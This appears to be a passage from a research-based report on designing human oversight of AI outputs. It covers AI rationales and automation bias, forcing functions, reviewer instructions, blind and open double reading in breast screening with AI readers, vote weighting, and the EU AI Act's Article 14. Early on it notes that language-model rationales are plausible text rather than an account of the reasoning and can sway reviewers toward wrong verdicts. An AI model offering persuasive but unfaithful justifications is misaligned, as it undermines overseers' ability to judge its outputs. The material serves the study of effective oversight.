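*The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier draft by the same team, reports on 72 experts and 156 community volunteers who evaluated proposals from a health competition run by MIT Solve. On criteria that call for personal judgement, they followed a recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on criteria they could check against facts. Experts and volunteers responded in much the same way.

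A language model produces both its recommendation and its rationale by predicting plausible text, so a weak recommendation can come with a fluent argument. The rationale is not a record of how the model reached the recommendation. Reviewers can check the argument against the proposal when a criterion is factual, but they have less to check it against when judging whether an idea is promising.

The draft also reports mouse activity. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for failing a proposal overruled it more often, particularly when they had a rationale. Close reading may have made them sceptical, or they may have decided to overrule the AI first and then looked for reasons to do so.

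The effect on quality is less settled. In the draft, evaluators with AI help failed proposals 9 percentage points more often than those without it. The 2025 paper warns that rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. Two secondary accounts, apparently of a later version, make stronger claims. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, rationales can reduce how often people correctly overrule flawed recommendations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, reports that recommendations alone improved decisions and that adding a rationale cancelled the improvement. Evaluators passed fewer weak proposals but rejected substantially more good ones. "Good" here means experts would have passed them, a weaker standard than a seeded error.

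A safer design might show the evidence for a recommendation, such as the sentence in a proposal that breaks a rule, and leave out the argument. The difference between factual and personal criteria supports this idea, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

The order in which information appears can also influence a verdict. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products as if buying them for a friend. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each of the three steps. The researchers had edited each summary into a positive and a negative version.

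| How far the AI summary moved people's attitude in its own direction | Summary first | Summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive summary | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

These estimates come from the study's statistical model and are for a participant with an average earlier rating. The AI summary had much more influence when it came first, while the customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. Asking reviewers whether an AI summary influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did.

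Some of this effect is reasonable, because people learn little from a summary once they have read the reviews it condenses, but they can still learn details from the reviews after reading a summary. Wang and colleagues measured how far each source moved the ratings when it appeared, so their main analysis doesn't show how much the order changed the final rating. The participants were shoppers with no right answer to find, so the study can't show whether reading the summary last makes people more accurate.

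For someone approving an AI summary of a patient's record, the equivalent would be to read the record first, which would take most of the time the summary was meant to save. This is more practical for an auditor who checks a small sample.

A stronger measure is to have the reviewer commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's advice. This should reduce anchoring and automation bias. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others in which people working with an AI did worse when it gave its answer and reasons before they had tried the problem. The paper's own participants made similar remarks in their notes.

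Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested asking people for a first judgement, along with two other cognitive forcing functions, which are changes to a task that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained the replacements it suggested.

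Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs: they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI. The table gives results for choosing which ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the first two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing design |
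|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, from 64% to 48%. They did not significantly change overall accuracy, apparently because participants also rejected some correct advice. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants still did far worse than people who had never seen its advice.

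Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs in these figures and found no significant differences among them. The result therefore supports slowing people down in general, but doesn't show that asking for a first judgement works better than a delay. It also doesn't support asking people why the AI might be wrong, because none of the three designs included that question, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) seems to attribute it to this experiment.

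Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less, so an organisation that picks the most popular design might pick the wrong one. The benefit was less consistent among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, they got better at finding the right ingredient to remove, but unlike the others, they did not significantly improve on the whole task, which also included choosing a replacement.

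The experiment's results don't include how long each decision took. A fixed 30-second delay per output would add 50 minutes to a day with 100 outputs. An independent first judgement can take as long as doing the work without AI, so an organisation may want to require it only for a random sample or for the most serious cases.

A first judgement also needs to be based on some knowledge, because someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to the guess. In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, everyone gave a probability before seeing the AI's answer, and they still became more confident in wrong answers afterwards. The studies didn't test whether this step helps, because no group skipped it. But most participants knew little about surgery or Lojban, and in the first study their initial answers were right only 55% of the time.

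### Telling reviewers what their task is

Experienced workers may not know what overseeing an AI involves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with a total of 12 people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two sets of 41 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

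Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and several felt frustrated, bored or useless. One said the layout looked like an ordinary exam, which brought back old grading habits.

Each of the four groups then designed a better screen on paper. All of them sorted or grouped the answers so that reviewers could concentrate on important ones, such as unusual answers or those with zero or full marks. Two left out the choice to accept or reject each mark and kept only a button to finish the task. One of these two also separated finding errors from correcting them.

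Faas and colleagues used the workshops to collect ideas and did not compare how many errors each approach caught. Regrading may well be the most accurate method. It gives an independent judgement if the grader decides on a mark before looking at the AI's. But it saves no time, so an organisation that wants a quicker check has to say which answers reviewers may leave unread.

The proposed screens have drawbacks too. Without an "accept" button, acceptance becomes the default, which can change how reviewers weigh blame for mistakes. Some participants wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about, but this would miss errors it made with high confidence. Adding a random sample of the other answers would reduce that problem.

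The description of the task can also determine which errors reviewers look for. One participant focused on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying. Both were checking the same AI, but the first would mostly find marks that were too high and the second marks that were too low.

A clearer instruction might be: "Find marks that are wrong in either direction. Grade these 15 answers before looking at the AI's mark. You don't need to regrade the rest." This leaves 80 seconds for each of the 15 answers. The suggestion is inferred from what went wrong in the workshops, and a test with seeded errors could show whether it helps.

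### Do these measures only make reviewers reject more?

The main objection to all these measures, and to general warnings about AI errors, is that they may make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

The guidance in Recchia and colleagues' second study did even worse, reducing trust only in correct answers. The arguments for both sides look better, because they seemed to help when the AI was wrong and did no detectable harm when it was right. But with 192 people and four questions each, the study could easily have missed a small harm.

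Figures from Buçinca and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a forcing design helps people tell right AI answers from wrong ones or only makes them more suspicious. When advice was shown at once, participants departed from the AI's choice on 36% of the questions where it was wrong and 28% of those where it was right. With a forcing design, they did so on 52% and 33%. If they had only become more suspicious, the second figure should have risen to about 43%. Their sensitivity therefore seems to have improved from about 0.2 to 0.5, though 0.5 is still low and sampling error could account for the difference.

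Better sensitivity doesn't guarantee fewer errors. The forcing designs added about 19 correct choices per 100 questions where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 per 100 where it was right. At those rates, they reduce total errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers would make about four more errors per 100 outputs. The designs would then be worth using only if missing a fault did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a sound output.

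An organisation can answer the objection for a particular measure by running the kind of randomised test described earlier, with seeded errors and sound outputs, and also recording how long reviewers take. One comparison group should work as usual, and a second should only be told to be stricter. If reviewers given the measure reject as many sound outputs as those told to be stricter, but catch more faults, the measure has done more than make them suspicious.

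A third comparison group should get the same extra time without the measure, because reviewers might do just as well with 30 more seconds to read. The test should also run for several weeks. People may think carefully about a new question the first few times and then answer it out of habit, which a 15-minute test can't detect.

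## Organising review by several people

A second reviewer can catch faults the first missed. How much a second review helps depends on whether the second reviewer knows the first verdict and on what happens when the two disagree. Much of the evidence comes from breast-cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most of these readers check images rather than AI outputs, but they make a similar pass-or-reject decision, and later diagnoses show who was right.

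### Four ways to use a second reviewer

Suppose a team reviews 100 outputs at five minutes each, and two reviewers working separately would disagree on 20 of them. The times below assume that a third reviewer takes five minutes to settle a disagreement, or that the original two take five minutes to discuss it. In the last row, a second reviewer checks 20 outputs that the first one doubted and a random 10 of the rest.

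| Arrangement | What the organisation learns | Where imitation can enter | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer sees the first verdict | One independent verdict and one that may depend on it | Every second verdict | 16.7 hours |
| Both review blind, and a third person settles disagreements | Two separate verdicts on every output | A shared AI tool or informal talk | 18.3 hours |
| Both review blind, then discuss disagreements | Two separate verdicts, plus reasons for the disputed ones | The discussion | 20 hours |
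| Second reviewer for doubtful and sampled outputs only | An estimate of what the first reviewer misses | Guessing why an output needs a second review | 10.8 hours |

A second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict and notes can build on them. But if the second reviewer only skims whatever a trusted colleague has passed, the organisation pays for two reviews and gets little more than one. A longer line of reviewers can also fall into a cascade, in which each reviewer follows the earlier verdicts instead of judging the output independently.

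German breast screening combines blind review with discussion. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with at least one head radiologist. The head radiologist may influence the others too much, but their separate verdicts are already recorded, so the programme can check whether discussion corrects or introduces mistakes.

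The fourth arrangement saves the most time because most outputs get only one review. Gaube and colleagues describe a version in which an operator monitors single outputs and an expert reviews borderline cases. The random sample matters because an over-reliant reviewer won't doubt the outputs whose faults they miss. If the first reviewer passes 80 outputs and eight are faulty, a sample of ten will contain one of the faulty outputs on average. That gives a rough estimate of the miss rate but leaves the other seven faults in place. The second reviewer shouldn't know which outputs were doubtful and which were sampled, because that would reveal the first reviewer's opinion.

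### Blind and open reading in breast screening

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and open second reading in the records of 1.1 million women in England. With blind reading, the software showed only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's decision. A third reader or a group settled every disagreement. The first two rows of the table are model estimates for women at their first screening.

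| | Blind | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls after the first reader recalls | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls after the first reader does not | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Final recall rate | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with a cancer found | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Across all screenings, when the first reader recalled a woman, blind second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and open second readers 33.0%. If the two sets of readings were otherwise alike, open readers went along with the recall in about 15% of the cases where they would have disagreed. At most centres, nobody else then checked the decision, because cases skip arbitration when both readers agree.

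Blind reading was associated with two fewer recalls per 1,000 women, with no significant difference in cancers found. But centres were not randomly assigned to blind or open reading. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%), and copying can't explain this because first readers decided first. They may have behaved differently because a colleague would see their verdict, or the centres may have differed in other ways. Six centres that used both methods showed a similar difference in final recall rates.

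Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which blind reading had the opposite effect on recalls. The screening programme alternated between blind and open reading each month, and the recall rate was 3.3% with blind reading and 2.9% with open reading. Blind reading found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women and open reading 6.5, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of cancers found at screening, rather than between screenings, was significantly higher with blind reading (83% compared with 76%).

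The rule for disagreements explains much of the contrast, because blind reading produces more of them. In the Dutch study, one reader's decision was enough to recall a woman, so each extra disagreement added a recall. In England, each disagreement led to another opinion, which could clear the woman.

The two studies also suggest that imitation worked in different directions. In the Dutch study, the second reader could not overturn the first reader's recall, so the lower recall rate with open reading suggests that second readers hesitated to recall women whom a colleague had cleared. English second readers showed no such hesitation. Dutch readers may have been more cautious because nobody would check their recall before it was sent to the woman.

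*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of adding a second reader, who did not know the first reader's decision, to 99,013 Dutch screenings. First readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, which raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings.

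Each additional cancer found therefore took about 1,200 readings by a second reader and 7.5 extra recalls. At about a minute each, the readings add up to roughly 20 hours of work. Coolen and colleagues point out that first readers might read differently if they knew nobody would read after them, so a programme that dropped the second reader might miss fewer than 82 cancers.

### Turning several verdicts into one

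Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and each reviewer rejects 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, with independent errors.

| Rule | Faults missed | Sound outputs rejected | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Reject if either of two rejects | 2 | 342 | 2,000 |
| Reject only if both reject | 18 | 38 | 2,000 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 5 | 99 | 2,320 |

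Rejecting an output if either of two reviewers objects makes sense when a missed fault does far more harm than a needless rejection. Having an equally good third reviewer settle disagreements gives the same verdicts as a majority of three, but 1,000 outputs need 2,320 reviews instead of 3,000 because the third person reads only the 320 disputed ones. The third reviewer should see the first two reviewers' findings but not their names.

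If two reviewers are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, the average of their scores is typically off by about 7. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by almost 9. *More Isn't Always Better* cites research in which simple averaging or majority voting usually beat people who chose which advice to follow. A manager who reads three scores and picks the most convincing one may therefore do worse than one who averages them.

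When reviewers differ in skill, the organisation can weight their verdicts by their record on seeded errors. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely and equally costly, the best weight for an independent reviewer who is right with probability p is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The better reviewer therefore outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. If a group with one 90% reviewer and two 70% reviewers decides by simple majority, it is right about 87% of the time, which is less often than its best member alone.

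A short record is a poor basis for these weights. A reviewer whose true accuracy is 80% will score 18 or more on about one in five 20-question tests, and 14 or less about as often. Until the records are long, the weights should stay close to equal.

Passes and rejections can also deserve different weights. If a reviewer rejects 60% of faulty outputs and 8% of sound ones, their rejection multiplies the odds of a fault by 7.5. A rejection from a second reviewer, who rejects 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, multiplies the odds by only 4. But a pass from the second reviewer is more reassuring, because it divides the odds of a fault by 4, compared with about 2.3 for a pass from the first.

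Voting is the wrong method when one reviewer can prove a fault. If Tom finds the bleeding episode on page nine and two colleagues approve the summary, someone should check page nine rather than count votes.

### When one reader is an AI

Replacing one reader with an AI saves reading time but creates more disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They paired the first reader's original decision with the output of a Google AI system, and 22 readers arbitrated as they would in normal work.

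People did 46% fewer screening readings, after allowing for mammograms the AI couldn't process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly estimates 32% less reader time and 60% more arbitration readings.

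After arbitration, a human reader paired with the AI was about as accurate as two human readers. However, arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the pair with the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that came to light between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. Afterwards, the figures were 9% and 6%.

In 93 cases, the arbitrators cleared a woman with cancer whom the AI had flagged. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked it correctly. The arbitrators had good reason to reject those marks, so these 36 cases are not clear evidence of under-reliance. The arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged.

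Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports a similar pattern in a trial with 54,991 women. After discussion, radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women a radiologist had flagged but only 4.6% of those the AI had flagged. These rates alone don't show that radiologists undervalued the AI, because whether they did depends on how many women in each group had cancer.

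*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists read second and could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist, and the second reader knew which for a random half of the cases.

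Radiologists acting as second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first reading and 13.6% when they didn't. Their final decisions were also more often correct when they knew it. They had read a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes, so this is a reason not to hide source labels from reviewers who know how a tool tends to fail.

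The second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors and added 68 of their own, with each breast counted separately. Thirteen of the new errors were cancers that the first reader had marked and the second dismissed. The first reader was the AI in all 13 cases, but in six of them the second reader didn't know that, so distrust of the AI label can't be the whole explanation. The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, which may have made readers dismiss some of its correct marks too. Cancer was much more common in this experiment than in normal screening, so the exact rates may not apply there.

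An AI can also select cases for another human review. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 cases (12.4%) for an additional check. Readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, about one for every 120 extra reviews. Coolen and colleagues' second readers needed about 1,200 readings per additional cancer. The programmes differ too much for a precise comparison, but selection can make extra reviews more productive. Selection can't help find faults that both the AI and the original readers missed.

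### Why two reviewers with the same AI adviser count for less

Two reviewers who don't see each other's verdicts can still depend on the same advice. In the German programme, for example, one or both radiologists may use the same AI system.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults, and so does the AI. If the two reviewers make independent errors, both miss a fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose each follows the AI on a random half of the outputs and judges the rest alone. Each still misses 20% of faults. But on a quarter of the outputs they both follow the AI, so they miss the same 20%. On the other three quarters, they both miss 4%. The overall chance that both miss a fault is

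0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.08

Twice as many faults now get past both reviewers, 8% instead of 4%. If n independent reviewers each miss 20% of faults, the chance that all of them miss a given fault is 0.2ⁿ, which equals 0.08 when n is about 1.6. The two reviewers are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and would be equivalent to one if they always followed the AI.

Showing the advice to only one of them would bring the figure back to 4%. Both could instead record an independent judgement before seeing the advice. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result and saw it only in the consensus meeting. Both designs lose some accuracy if the AI is much better than the reviewers, because at least one reviewer reaches a verdict without its advice.

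### Dissent, anonymity and reasons

An organisation can ask someone to argue against a verdict whether or not they believe it is wrong. Real dissent can weaken a majority's influence, as it did when one AI in a panel disagreed with the others, but assigned dissent is weaker evidence that the verdict is wrong. A colleague who objects to three outputs in a hundred has probably noticed something, whereas a devil's advocate objects to all hundred, so only their arguments are informative.

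In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a large language model play devil's advocate in groups that received advice from another AI. The model argued against either the other AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion, and in some versions it also replied to the group's comments. They found some evidence that arguing against the other AI's recommendation helped groups rely on that AI more appropriately. The devil's advocate usually didn't make the work feel much harder.

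Whether a devil's advocate model argues against the majority or against the AI matters most when the group has already rejected bad advice from the AI, because a model that opposes the majority would then defend the AI's mistake. But a model that always argues against the AI also attacks correct advice. An organisation should therefore test a devil's advocate on correct outputs as well as seeded errors.

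Anonymous verdicts can make it easier to contradict a senior colleague, but Deutsch and Gerard's experiment showed that they don't prevent informational influence. In a team of three, people can also guess who wrote what. Blind review avoids both problems until everyone has recorded a verdict. The organisation should still store the names, because it needs them to train reviewers and weight their verdicts.

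Rotating who speaks first prevents one person from always having that advantage. Judging by the ICML trial, the benefit is probably small, but rotation takes almost no effort. In open sequential review, it may be better for the more experienced person to go second. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers performed better than first readers in both blind and open reading, perhaps because senior staff more often read second.

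Rewarding agreement encourages copying, so an organisation can instead ask reviewers to record where a fault is and why it matters. It can then assess whether this evidence supports the verdict. This would expose verdicts that are right for the wrong reason, as when the AI in Warren and colleagues' study flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong place. Reviewers who pass an output could record which pages they checked. If each note took 30 seconds, reviewing 100 outputs would take 50 minutes longer. The screening studies didn't test whether such notes reduce copying.

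### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to change their verdicts, since general warnings had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

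Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

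The article doesn't say whether the second person may see the first verdict. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this either. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes British readers as working separately, even though the second may know the first one's decision. Coolen and colleagues give "independent" as another name for open reading. The Act's introductory notes suggest that it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically, but a log of two confirmations doesn't prove that each person checked.

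The rule's purpose supports a stricter reading. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. A second person who confirms a match because a colleague did has the power to stop a mistake but may lack the knowledge to recognise it.

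Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If neither sees the other's decision and their errors are independent, both will confirm 4% of false matches. If the second checker sees the first's confirmation and adopts it in 15% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, as English screening readers seem to have done, both will confirm about 6%.

Even if neither checker sees the other's decision, both see the match that the AI proposes. To reduce the AI's influence, an organisation could show each checker several similar faces without revealing which one the AI chose. The checkers would then have to compare the faces themselves, and the organisation would act only if both picked the AI's match.
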